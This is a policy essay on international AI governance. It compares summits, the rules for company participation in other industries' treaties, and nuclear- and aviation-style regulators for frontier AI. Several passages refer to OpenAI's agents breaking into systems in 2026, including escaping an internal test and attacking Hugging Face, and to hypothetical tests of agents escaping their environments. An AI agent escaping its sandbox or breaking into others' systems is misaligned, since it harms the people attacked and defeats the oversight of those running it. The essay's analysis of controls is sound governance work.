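Yew and Judge's best example concerns evaluations. In their safety frameworks, companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model needs more safeguards. But when lawmakers propose binding rules, the companies say the science of testing is too young. In 2024 Amodei gave this as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" in his response to SB 1047, a Californian bill on the largest models. More research then makes the voluntary system look more scientific, which weakens the case for replacing it. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a bigger fire can't cross it.

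The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A test can be good enough to guide a company that can revise it every few months, yet too crude to write into a law that takes years to amend. Yew and Judge accept that the safety techniques may work. Their evidence is what companies have said and published, and they do not measure whether any regulator did less as a result. They also do not show that companies exaggerate the risk of catastrophe; their argument covers safety tools in general, including those for bias and privacy.

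The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* deals more directly with catastrophe. It notes that large parts of the industry fought SB 1047 "with all their might", although the bill would have required basic documentation and review only from the biggest developers. AI Now sees this opposition as proof that companies' enthusiasm for safety ends when a rule might bind them. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

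The companies' defenders can cite the same episode. SB 1047 was about catastrophes, such as attacks that kill many people or cause at least $500 million in damage. If talk of catastrophe was meant to avoid regulation, it backfired, because it helped to inspire a bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed. The companies that resist safety rules are also not always the ones that warn most about danger. Meta, which has often played down catastrophic risk, refused to sign the EU's code of practice.

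The EU code is a better example for the critics, since Google and Microsoft got the change they wanted on discrimination while the rules on catastrophic risks stayed compulsory. Companies may find rules on catastrophic risks easier to accept than rules on discrimination, which affect many more of their ordinary products. But the code still placed significant demands on them, such as outside evaluation.

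Companies also write about harms other than catastrophes. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, from 2022 to 2025. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the start, while weapons and cyber risks got more attention in the last two years. Companies largely neglected addiction to chatbots and the loss of skills among people who rely on them. Academic researchers also neglected these harms, which were the subject of about ten of the 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025.

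Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies deal with harms that laws cover or that put customers off. That would explain the neglect of addiction, since a company earns more when people use its product more. A keyword search shows only that a company mentioned a subject, not how much it spent on it, and the explanation is Chalkidis and Søgaard's own judgement. Still, it fits the evidence better than the idea that companies use future harms to distract from every present one.

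The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 weakened the claim that loss of control is a distant worry. They had victims, and Australia responded with plans for new regulation rather than more research. But they were not catastrophes, and someone can want strict rules on rogue agents without believing that AI might wipe out humanity. The incidents make it harder to separate present harms from future ones, because an agent that breaks into a statistics portal is doing on a small scale what people fear stronger systems will do.

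In recent years, politicians have more often justified delaying regulation by the need to win than by the risk of catastrophe. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a belief among policymakers that they must remove safeguards to stop China or the United States from dominating AI, and thinks that doing so makes every country less secure. Vance expressed this attitude in his Paris speech, and he hardly needed companies' warnings about rogue AI to oppose European rules.

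### Whether one fear crowds out another

Critics of Bletchley also feared that people who hear about extinction would stop caring about discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis later. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or described its benefits, then asked how much various AI risks worried them.

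Headlines about catastrophic AI risks made people more worried about those risks without reducing their concern about present harms. The sample was large enough that a substantial drop in that concern would have been hard to miss. Participants in every group worried more about present harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against a simple claim about psychology, but it doesn't show what happens at a summit. The participants were ordinary people in two rich countries, not diplomats, and they answered straight after reading a few headlines, whereas the public has heard warnings about AI for years. They could also worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, while a host who gives the morning to biological weapons has to put discrimination in the afternoon or leave it out. An experiment on agendas would have to make people divide a fixed number of hours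 or a fixed budget.

### How the participants change the agenda

Each change of direction between the summits followed a change of host, which suggests that hosts matter more than anyone else. But there have been only four summits, and other things changed between them. For example, Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, so a British host might also have struggled to get agreement on a strong safety text that February.

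Comparing two groups at the same summit avoids some of this difficulty. At Bletchley, the UK government's smaller session with AI developers produced a statement that dealt only with testing. This fits the suspicion that developers who meet as a group will talk mostly about frontier models. But the chair had set the session's subject, so the choice of guests may have had little effect on the statement.

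The Seoul summit suggests that a larger group need not weaken safety. The leaders' declaration was short and general, while the larger group of ministers, which included those of India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, agreed on a much more detailed statement. But ministers' texts are often longer than leaders' texts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The UN submissions are the clearest sign that different participants want different things, since a meeting based only on the priorities governments ticked would have started with capacity-building. However, the submissions don't show whether participants got what they wanted. Letting people in also doesn't guarantee that anyone will discuss their subject. A month after the unusually open summit in Delhi, MAP-AI, a project that tries to bring more civil society groups into AI talks, still complained that human rights were missing from many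 of the summits (*Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation*, 2026).

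## Rules for company participation, and what other industries show

The host of each AI summit decides what companies may do there. Other international bodies have long had set rules, which range from excluding companies to giving them a vote. Daugirdas, in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, cites an estimate that 56% of international organisations gave private groups some access in 1990, and that more than 90% did two decades later. She argues that governments remain in control because they can withdraw an invitation as easily as they extend one. If she is right, governments can choose the terms on which AI companies take part.

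### Tobacco: keeping companies out

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. In 2008 the treaty's members adopted guidelines on how to do this (WHO 2013). They start from the premise that there is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. Under the guidelines, governments should deal with tobacco companies only as far as they must to regulate them, and in public if possible. They should not put anyone who works for the industry on a committee that makes health policy, or on a delegation to the treaty's conferences. Officials should declare past jobs in the industry and give up any direct financial interest in it.

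Article 5.3 is legally binding, but the guidelines only encourage governments to follow these rules as far as national law allows. *SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Assunta and Dorotheo, 2015) compared seven Southeast Asian governments and found that most did keep the industry off their delegations. *Who calls the shots in tobacco control policy?* (2019) found that some European governments read Article 5.3 as little more than a duty to be open about meetings. Finland and Ireland let companies comment on proposals but not negotiate over them. A few interviewees there said the comments were sometimes useful on practical details.

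Tobacco companies objected to the guidelines from the start. *Impact of implementation of the WHO FCTC on the tobacco industry's behaviour* (2019) quotes the head of British American Tobacco calling them a recipe to "vilify and marginalise legitimate, tax-paying, regulated businesses". The companies also found ways around the rules. So many industry representatives attended the treaty's conferences as members of the public that governments began to discuss vetting the audience, according to *Tobacco is "our industry and we must support it"* (2016). *European Union implementation of Article 5.3* (2018) describes how law firms and other third parties lobbied for the companies in Brussels.

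At the most recent tobacco control conference, in November 2025, a delegate from an EU country said other delegations repeated the industry's arguments, sometimes word for word. Swissinfo's *La lotta mondiale contro il tabacco è ostacolata dalle ingerenze dell'industria* reports that governments postponed two decisions until 2027, including one on companies' claims that newer products do less harm. Gan Quan of Vital Strategies, a health organisation, called the make-up of the delegations "a bit out of control", according to Tobacco Reporter's *HPW Says ‘Industry Interference’ Stalled COP Decisions* (2025). Expose Tobacco's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), which campaigners compile, scored 100 countries on how well they resist the industry. Scores worsened in 46 countries and improved in 34. Only 14 countries had a register of lobbyists.

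It is hard to tell whether excluding the tobacco industry has reduced smoking. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) credits Article 5.3 with weakening the industry, and notes that Britain has both strong tobacco policies and a good record of following the article. But a government determined to reduce smoking would probably do both anyway. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* compared 30 countries and found weaker policies and more smoking where the industry interfered more. But the industry may have more influence in countries where more people smoke.

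Benjamin Dessart of Universal Corporation, a tobacco supplier, argued the opposite in 2026. Across 48 European countries, he found no significant link between how fully a country had implemented the treaty and how much its tobacco use fell from 2000 to 2025 (Tobacco Reporter's *GTNF Keynote Challenges Tobacco Control’s Approach* (2026)). But his analysis covered the whole treaty, so it doesn't isolate the effect of excluding companies. He also praised the United States, which never joined the treaty and consults the industry. By his own figures, tobacco use fell by 23.4% there, less than in Britain, Austria, Sweden or Norway, all parties to the treaty.

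Governments that applied these guidelines to AI would have to keep company staff off their delegations and refuse to endorse any voluntary arrangement with the industry, including the Seoul commitments, the Paris Call and the White House Accord. This strictness makes sense for cigarettes, which kill people who use them as intended, and whose danger doctors discovered without the companies' help. It fits AI less well, because most uses of AI are harmless or helpful and governments need the developers' test results. But the rule on delegations makes sense for any industry, because it stops companies from representing governments in talks about how to regulate those same companies.

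### Labour: giving employers and workers a vote

The International Labour Organization (ILO) gives business a vote. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to its yearly conference, and each delegate has one vote. The government has to choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations, and a committee hears complaints that a delegate doesn't represent them. The delegates vote independently, so a country's worker delegate can vote against its government.

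A new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes. If everyone votes, employers have a quarter of the votes and can't block a convention alone. If all the employers oppose it and all the workers support it, it needs the votes of five-sixths of the government delegates to pass, so the employers can block it if slightly more than a sixth of those delegates join them.

The ILO has adopted more than 190 conventions in this way since 1919, and by 2020 every member had ratified the one on the worst forms of child labour. But governments can decline to ratify a convention, and they often do when employers dislike it. In 1996 the employers' group refused to support a convention on people who work from home. The conference adopted it anyway, but few countries have ratified it. In 2012 a dispute over the right to strike stopped the committee that reviews countries' compliance from examining any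 individual cases that year. In 2023 the ILO's governing body asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion on the dispute.

The ILO's system relies on every country having employers and workers, who have their own organisations and must bargain with each other anyway. Very few countries have a frontier AI developer. If Barbados had to send a company delegate to talks on AI, it would probably choose a local bank or hotel group that buys AI, whose interests may be closer to the public's than to OpenAI's. A vote would also give developers formal power they don't have now. The ILO's system suits rules on how employers use AI much better than rules on which models are too dangerous to release.

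### Ozone: industry experts without a vote

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and they have since banned nearly all of them. Governments make the decisions, but technical committees advise them on which uses of a chemical have a workable replacement. Many committee members work for companies that make or use the chemicals. They serve as individuals, declare their interests and are not supposed to recommend policy.

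A committee of engineers from several companies can check a claim that no official could judge alone. If an electronics maker says it can't clean circuit boards without CFCs, an engineer from a rival that has already stopped using them can explain how. Edward Parson, in his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives these committees much of the credit for the speed of the CFC phase-out. Companies had a reason to send good engineers, because those engineers learned about the alternatives early.

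The Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful environmental treaty. Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040. It helped that the biggest chemical companies could sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, opposed limits until 1986 and then supported them.

Progress was slower where users had less to gain. American strawberry growers said they could not do without methyl bromide, a pesticide. In 2005, when rich countries were due to stop using it, the United States got an exemption for more than a third of its earlier consumption. Some replacements for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the Montreal Protocol in 2016 to limit those too.

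AI talks could use committees like these to answer narrow technical questions, such as how long a safety test takes or whether a safeguard slows a model down. But in the ozone case, people outside the industry could measure the harm. University chemists predicted it in 1974, and British scientists in Antarctica found the ozone hole in 1985. Nobody can measure an unreleased AI model from outside the company. Developers also lack a substitute to sell, because the skill that makes a model dangerous is often the one customers want. For example, a model that is good at finding security holes can help people fix or exploit them.

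### Shipping: company staff on national delegations

Only governments vote at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, but they can put anyone on their delegations. The research group InfluenceMap reported in 2017 that 31% of the countries at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee had brought business representatives. A private company in Virginia runs the Marshall Islands' register of ships, one of the largest in the world, and its staff have represented the country at the IMO. The New York Times reported in 2021 that when the islands' foreign minister, Tony de Brum, came to argue for climate targets in 2015, he had to compete with the company's staff for his country's seat.

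The IMO has acted much faster on oil spills than on greenhouse gases. Large oil spills from tankers fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s. Better rules contributed to this, including the double-hull requirement that the IMO adopted in 1992, two years after the United States had acted alone. Shipowners also want to avoid spills because they can lose the ship and pay heavily for the clean-up. The harm from greenhouse gases, by contrast, falls mostly on other people. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol gave the IMO the task of cutting ships' emissions, but it did not set a target until 2018.

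Industry sometimes supported rules that governments delayed. In October 2025 governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone a decision on charging ships for their emissions, after the United States had threatened countries that supported the charge. The main international association of shipowners had wanted the measure to pass.

AI summits have no general rule against participants bringing company staff as delegates, so what happened to de Brum could happen there too. But a small country would have less to offer an AI developer. Shipowners can register a ship almost anywhere, so small states that run registers matter at the IMO. OpenAI would gain little from a seat on the Marshall Islands' delegation, because the American government already listens to it.

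### Climate: open doors and published counts

UN climate conferences admit companies, trade associations and campaigners in large numbers, and have no general rule against conflicts of interest. Since 2023 the UN has asked participants to say whom they represent when they register. Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of campaigners, counts the fossil-fuel lobbyists on the participant lists. It found 2,456 in Dubai in 2023, 1,773 in Baku in 2024 and 1,602 in Belém in 2025, where they made up about one in 25 participants.

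For the conference in Antalya in November 2026, the coalition counted organisations instead of people, so its figures cannot be compared with those for earlier years. UA.News' *At COP31, delegates from 103 industry groups outnumbered delegations from vulnerable countries* reports that 60 of the 103 groups on the list represented the fossil-fuel industry. The others included banks and Amazon, which the coalition added because they lobby on climate policy. Thirty-one of the groups' representatives were on official national delegations. They could probably do more than hundreds of lobbyists with guest badges, since delegates attend the negotiations.

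The number of lobbyists at a climate conference is a poor predictor of its outcome. Dubai had the most lobbyists, but it produced the first conference agreement to call for a transition away from fossil fuels. Belém had far fewer, and its main decision did not mention fossil fuels by name. Climate conferences work by consensus, so an oil-exporting country can block a decision whether or not any oil company attends. Journalists and voters can still use the counts to ask a government why it gave a lobbyist a delegate's badge.

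AI summits could easily publish similar lists, but deciding whom to count would be harder. An oil company's lobbyist at a climate conference is fairly easy to recognise, but a safety researcher from Anthropic may have come to warn governments about the company's own products, to argue for rules that suit the company, or both.

### Why the results differed

| | Can people use the product safely? | Can the companies profit from a substitute? | Who outside the industry has the expertise? | Can outsiders see whose interests a speaker represents? |
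|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Not cigarettes | Partly, from e-cigarettes | Doctors and health researchers | Often not, as few countries register lobbyists |
| Labour | Yes, in most jobs | No, though a rule costs less if rivals must follow it too | Workers and labour inspectors | Yes, each delegate has a declared side |
| Ozone | No, because the chemicals escape | Yes, for chemical makers | Scientists on the damage, but fewer people on the engineering | Mostly, as committee members declare interests |
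| Shipping | Yes, apart from pollution | Rarely, since cleaner fuels cost more | Some coastguards, inspectors and academics | Often not, as company staff can speak for countries |
| Fossil fuels | Not without emissions | Partly, but makers of wind and solar power gain more | Climate scientists | Partly, since 2023 |
| Frontier AI | Yes, in most uses | Unclear | A few government institutes and independent testers | Partly, as a few bodies require declarations |

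Five industries are too few to separate the effects of four conditions, but some comparisons help. Governments had good independent science on both ozone and climate, but they made much faster progress on ozone. This was partly because replacing CFCs was a far smaller job than replacing oil and coal, and partly because the companies selling CFCs could make money from the replacements. Shipping is a better comparison because the participation rules were the same for spills and emissions. The IMO did well on spills, which shipowners had their own reasons to prevent, but badly on emissions, where they had no such reasons. Similarly, the American chemical industry cut its accidents more successfully than its pollution.

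Rules for company participation probably matter less than what companies stand to gain. AI developers don't want their models stolen or their agents attacking the developers' own networks, so governments could safely let them help draft rules on both. Developers would lose customers under a rule that delayed their next model, so governments should give companies less say in drafting it.

AI differs most from the other industries in who holds the expertise. Industry built nearly 90% of the world's most notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*. A developer can build a model without knowing how dangerous it is, and independent testers have found serious problems in models they did not build. But if governments shut out developers as completely as the tobacco treaty shuts out cigarette companies,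 they would lose most of the people who know how the newest models work.

### Declaring interests

If companies take part, everyone else needs to know who works for them. WHO has one of the strictest systems. Its framework for dealing with outside groups, adopted in 2016, covers charities and foundations as well as companies. WHO must check a group's interests before working with it, and publishes information about the group's funding and governance in a register. Daugirdas explains that developing countries led the campaign for the framework. By 2012 the Gates Foundation was WHO's second-largest contributor, behind only the United States, and had earmarked nearly all of its money for projects it chose itself.

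AI talks would need rules as broad as these, because company money can reach charities, universities and governments. Nanjira Sambuli pointed out in the Carnegie Council article that participants are unlikely to depart far from the interests of a company that pays for them to attend. Companies' contributions to the UN's Global Dialogue must already be public, but it would be safer to put any travel money in a common fund, so that no delegate relies on a particular company to attend.

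BTW Media suggests publishing a card beside each speech that lists the speaker's employer, financial interests and authority to speak for others. This would be cheap and would have helped at summits where the same organisation appeared as academic one year and industrial the next.

Disclosure is not enough, however. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by asking people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to reveal this, they inflated their advice even more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough and made worse estimates. Diplomats may be warier than these volunteers, but they often know less about AI than the volunteers knew about the jar.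 A delegate who learns that an expert owns shares in an AI developer still needs advice from a second expert who doesn't.

### *Tech at the Table*

The Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table*, published in September 2026, proposes a general design for company participation in international AI governance. The design is meant to get governments the knowledge they need from companies without letting economic power determine who has access or influence. Its three principles are role-based participation, independently assessable reporting and structural accountability.

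*Role-based participation* means that organisers decide beforehand why a company is attending and how they will use what it tells them. A developer might explain its test results, and a hospital might describe how AI works on its wards. Neither would get a say in the whole agenda just because it was large or famous. Less famous companies are also worth inviting. According to *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* (Cheney, 2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, wanted to learn how businesses govern AI day to day where national laws are missing.

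*Independently assessable reporting* means that outsiders can check what a company reports. The G7 already has a voluntary system in which AI developers describe how they manage risks. Brookings found that its flexibility attracted a wide range of organisations but made their reports hard to compare. If one company reports that it tested its model "extensively" and another that its model failed 12 of 5,000 tests, a government can't tell which model is safer. To compare the models, the government would need both companies to run the same tests and a third party to repeat some.

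*Structural accountability* would build consequences into the arrangement, so that they don't depend on a company's goodwill or a minister's mood. For example, a company that gave false evidence could lose its right to speak for two years. That penalty would be mild for a developer with friends in government, so the principle works best when national law backs it.

The Center also surveyed 32 private-sector actors. A plurality thought stronger mandatory accountability would lead to better outcomes for both their own organisations and the public. This is consistent with some AI executives' requests for compulsory testing, and it suggests that businesses do not always oppose binding rules.

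A plurality only means that more respondents chose this answer than any other. With four possible answers, 12 of the 32 could be enough, leaving 20 who chose something else. Even in a random sample of 32, a result of 12 would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Organisations that agree to answer questions about AI governance may also be unusually keen on it. The Center itself says the sample can't establish the view of the private sector as a whole.

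The survey also cannot show what frontier developers want, because there are so few of them that they could all disagree with the majority and barely change the result. A company that buys AI might well welcome strict duties on the companies that sell it. People may also support "accountability" in principle but object to a specific draft law.

### One meeting under these rules

Suppose forty governments meet to agree on a standard for how developers should test whether an AI agent will break out of its test environment. Each government intends to write the standard into national law.

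The organisers ask for evidence six months beforehand. Any developer that wants to speak must report every such test it ran in the past two years, in the same format, including failures and tests it stopped early. Government institutes repeat a sample of these tests. Universities, unions and companies that agents have attacked, such as Hugging Face, can also send evidence.

Everyone who will speak, draft or vote, including diplomats and charities, declares their employers over the past three years, their shares and their sources of funding. The organisers publish the declarations a month before the meeting. People with a financial interest in a developer may give evidence but may not help write the standard.

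Nine people from government institutes and universities write the draft. A separate committee of company engineers, like the ozone committees, answers their technical questions in writing. Companies, campaigners and unions see the draft on the same day and have three weeks to comment. The drafters publish each version with a short note on the main changes and who asked for them.

Only governments vote, and no delegation includes anyone who works for a developer. The governments themselves decide how often an agent may escape before the developer has to stop, because this limit determines how much danger other people must accept. They publish the votes and as much of the evidence as security allows.

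These rules would make some kinds of influence much harder. A company could not show the drafters only its best results, or get a private preview of the text. But the organisers might struggle to find nine good drafters, because many people who understand frontier models have recently worked for a developer, and some still own its shares.

A company could still steer the standard through details that look purely technical. Suppose an agent escapes once in every 1,000 runs on average. A test of 200 runs has only an 18% chance of catching an escape, while a test of 3,000 runs has a 95% chance. If the engineers' committee says that 3,000 runs would be too expensive, the drafters may settle for 200 without realising how much safety they have given up. At least one government institute would have to run the test itself to check the cost.

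Developers would also push for different kinds of test. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five companies. Anthropic suggests assigning outside assessors to companies at random, which would stop a developer from choosing a lenient one. Google wants established audit firms to start by checking whether a company has followed its own stated process, so a company with an undemanding process could pass easily. Meta rejects government review before release, and its statement does not mention outside audits. The drafters could use these disagreements, as the ozone committees did, by asking each company to criticise the others' proposals.

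The rule on delegations would not stop a company from briefing its home government the week before the talks. The government's delegates could then repeat the company's arguments, as some apparently did at the tobacco conference, and might sincerely agree with them. Publishing company submissions next to governments' proposed amendments would at least let a journalist spot identical sentences. A trade association or law firm could also speak for a developer without saying so, unless the declarations had to name clients as well as employers.

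If the rules became too burdensome, the largest developers could focus on meetings that suit them better. Sambuli warned that powerful governments and companies can retreat to exclusive gatherings such as Davos when an open forum can't enforce anything. The forty governments would have some protection against this because they plan to turn the standard into law, so developers would have to obey it even if they stayed away from the talks.

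The standard would also need regular revision as agents improved. Ministers and reporters would probably attend the first meeting but ignore later ones about technical questions, such as whether a new kind of system counts as an agent. Companies could still send engineers to those later meetings, while governments would send only a few officials.

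## Proposals for an international AI regulatory body

A permanent international body could keep a testing standard up to date and check that countries apply it, because its staff would work year-round. Ministers who meet for two days a year can't do either.

None of the main proposals that governments and the UN made in 2026 would create an agency that can order a company to stop, as the phrase "international AI regulatory body" suggests. One would give countries common terms and methods for managing risk, and another would create a treaty organisation in Shanghai. People who say they support a global body may want very different things from it.

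### What such a body could do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out eight functions that international bodies could perform. Four concern research and access: studying AI safety, building agreement on risks and opportunities, developing frontier models, and helping more people use them. The other four are setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. Three of the eleven writers worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so company staff helped shape these ideas before the first AI safety summit.

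A new body is least needed for building scientific consensus, because the UN's scientific panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report already do this. Ho and colleagues worried that governments would politicise such a panel. Government delegates to the UN's climate panel approve its summary line by line, which gives them a stake in the result but also a chance to soften it. Governments don't approve the AI panel's findings, so they can't soften them, though they may find them easier to ignore.

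ISO and IEC, two non-governmental federations of national standards bodies, publish voluntary AI standards, and the EU has its code of practice. But there is no single accepted test for the most dangerous abilities, so a test result from one country may not mean much in another. Ho and colleagues say common standards would spare each country the work of writing its own, but they warn that international standard-setting is usually slow. They suggest that smaller groups of states may need to deal with urgent risks first.

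Little is done to check whether anyone follows the standards. The mildest form of checking is self-reporting, which countries do for their emissions under the Paris climate agreement. An international body could also examine each country's regulator and certify those it finds adequate, or send its own inspectors into data centres. In AI, the G7 collects voluntary reports from developers, and national institutes test models by agreement with them. No international body certifies AI regulators or inspects data centres.

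A few governments control key AI inputs. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have restricted sales to China of advanced chips or the machines that make them. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They promised to work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

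Emergency response is not on the 2023 list, but it is hard to leave out after the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. According to VOA, the incident channel between the United States and China was still not operational on 16 November, and the two sides relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials. Nuclear power offers an encouraging precedent. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report such accidents quickly.

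Ho and colleagues suggest that governments and companies form a partnership to share AI's benefits, partly modelled on Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine purchases for poor countries. The partnership could buy or develop AI systems for people whom companies neglect. It could also reward countries that accept safety rules by giving them access to good models, much as Altman proposed for his US-led forum in 2026. But a model powerful enough to be an attractive reward may also be dangerous to share.

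There are good reasons to give some of these functions to separate bodies. Until 1974, a single American agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up after critics complained that it put promotion ahead of regulation. An AI agency that both distributed models and judged their safety would face the same conflict of interest.

### The nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to check that countries weren't using it to make bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept these checks. They work like this:

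1. The country declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it.
2. Inspectors compare the country's records with what they find. They weigh and sample material, and leave seals and cameras behind. They are looking for a gap large enough to matter, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a country would need for one bomb.
3. If the inspectors find a gap or can't get in, they report it to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors, which decides whether the country has broken its agreement.
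4. The Board reports a breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The UN Security Council can be slow to impose sanctions after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) refers a country to it. The IAEA's Board of Governors reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the Council first imposed sanctions that December. An AI developer can release several models in those ten months.

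An AI regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would probably count chips instead of plutonium. Ho and colleagues note that training advanced models takes so much computing power that outsiders may be able to track developers' largest projects. They compare inspections of large data centres, in part, to the IAEA's work.

Suppose a Canadian company wants to train a frontier model, Heron, on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Canada declares the data centre, the chips and the planned training to the agency. Inspectors check the number of chips against the manufacturer's sales records and install equipment that logs how the chips are used.

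At the end, the logs should account for 9 million chip-days, but they cover only 7.5 million. The company says the other chips were idle, but the data centre's electricity use never fell, so the inspectors suspect somebody used a sixth of the computing power to train a second, undeclared model. If Canada can't explain the gap, the Board can refer the case to the Security Council.

The treaty would also need a capability threshold, because inspectors can't tell whether Heron is safe by counting chips. It might require a developer to stop training if a model breaks out of its test environment more than once in 1,000 runs. Inspectors would watch the tests or repeat them while Heron was still in training. If it failed, Canada would have to order the company to stop, and the inspectors would return to check that it had.

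The IAEA has much weaker powers over nuclear accidents than over nuclear weapons. Its inspectors have a legal right to look for missing nuclear material, but its standards for preventing reactor accidents are mostly advisory, and its safety experts visit when a country invites them. People who want an "IAEA for AI" because they worry about rogue agents are therefore asking for a right to inspect for safety, which the IAEA doesn't have.

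The treaty also lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967. These countries accept only limited, voluntary inspections. If an AI treaty copied this exemption, inspectors could examine Heron in Canada but would have no right to examine the leading American and Chinese models. Without the exemption, the United States and China would have to let inspectors in, but they have the most to hide and could veto any sanctions against themselves.

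### The aviation model

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards for matters such as training pilots, maintaining aircraft and investigating accidents. Each country writes them into its own law or tells ICAO where its rules differ. ICAO's auditors then check whether the country's regulator has enough legal power and trained inspectors, and whether it makes airlines fix the faults it finds. ICAO publishes the main results, but other governments decide whether to keep that country's airlines out.

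In 2015 ICAO announced that Thailand had failed to correct serious weaknesses in how it licensed airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand set up a new regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017. ICAO had no power to fine anyone, and Thailand acted largely because its airlines were losing business.

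*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave the companies to national regulators. Certified countries could ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them specialised chips. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so each new member would add to the pressure on countries outside. The proposal excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

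Under this design, the organisation's auditors would visit Canada every few years to read its AI law, interview its regulator, and perhaps look at how it had handled a few earlier models. They would probably never see Heron, and Canada's regulator would decide whether the company could train and release it.

If the regulator approved Heron without proper tests, other countries might not find out until Heron caused harm or the auditors came back. The organisation could then suspend Canada's certificate. Every Canadian firm that sold AI abroad would suffer, including those unconnected to Heron, so they would all have a reason to want a strict regulator at home.

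The trade bans work only if enough countries join. Suppose an uncertified country earns $5 billion a year from exports that rely on AI, and proper regulation would cost it $1 billion. If certified countries buy 10% of those exports, staying out costs it $500 million, which is less than the cost of regulating. If they buy 30%, staying out costs $1.5 billion, and regulating is cheaper. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major countries could start the system and draw others in. In this example, those founders would together need to buy more than 20% of the country's AI-reliant exports to make regulating the cheaper choice.

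The bans would also hurt the countries that impose them. If the United States stayed out, members would have to give up American models and everything made with them, and they couldn't threaten to withhold chips that American companies design. Customs officers would struggle to tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design a pump. The system would put far more pressure on a small country than on a large one, as Barbados found when the anti-money-laundering task force put it on the grey list.

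The aviation model is still easier to start than the nuclear one, because a country can pass an audit without letting foreigners read its companies' most valuable secrets. But it relies on national regulators to notice problems. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. An auditor would have needed to ask beforehand whether American law covered internal tests, whereas inspectors under a nuclear-style treaty might have been watching the test.

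### The Call for Control

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched the most direct request for a new body on 21 September 2026. Their joint statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
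- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on what exists and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

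The first request is oddly worded because a company can promise to test its models, but only a law can make testing mandatory, and the leaders who signed did not promise to pass one. "Explore" is also a cautious verb. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds. The statement also does not say what states should do once they meet. If Heron crossed a threshold, the institution could call a meeting, but the company could continue training during the talks.

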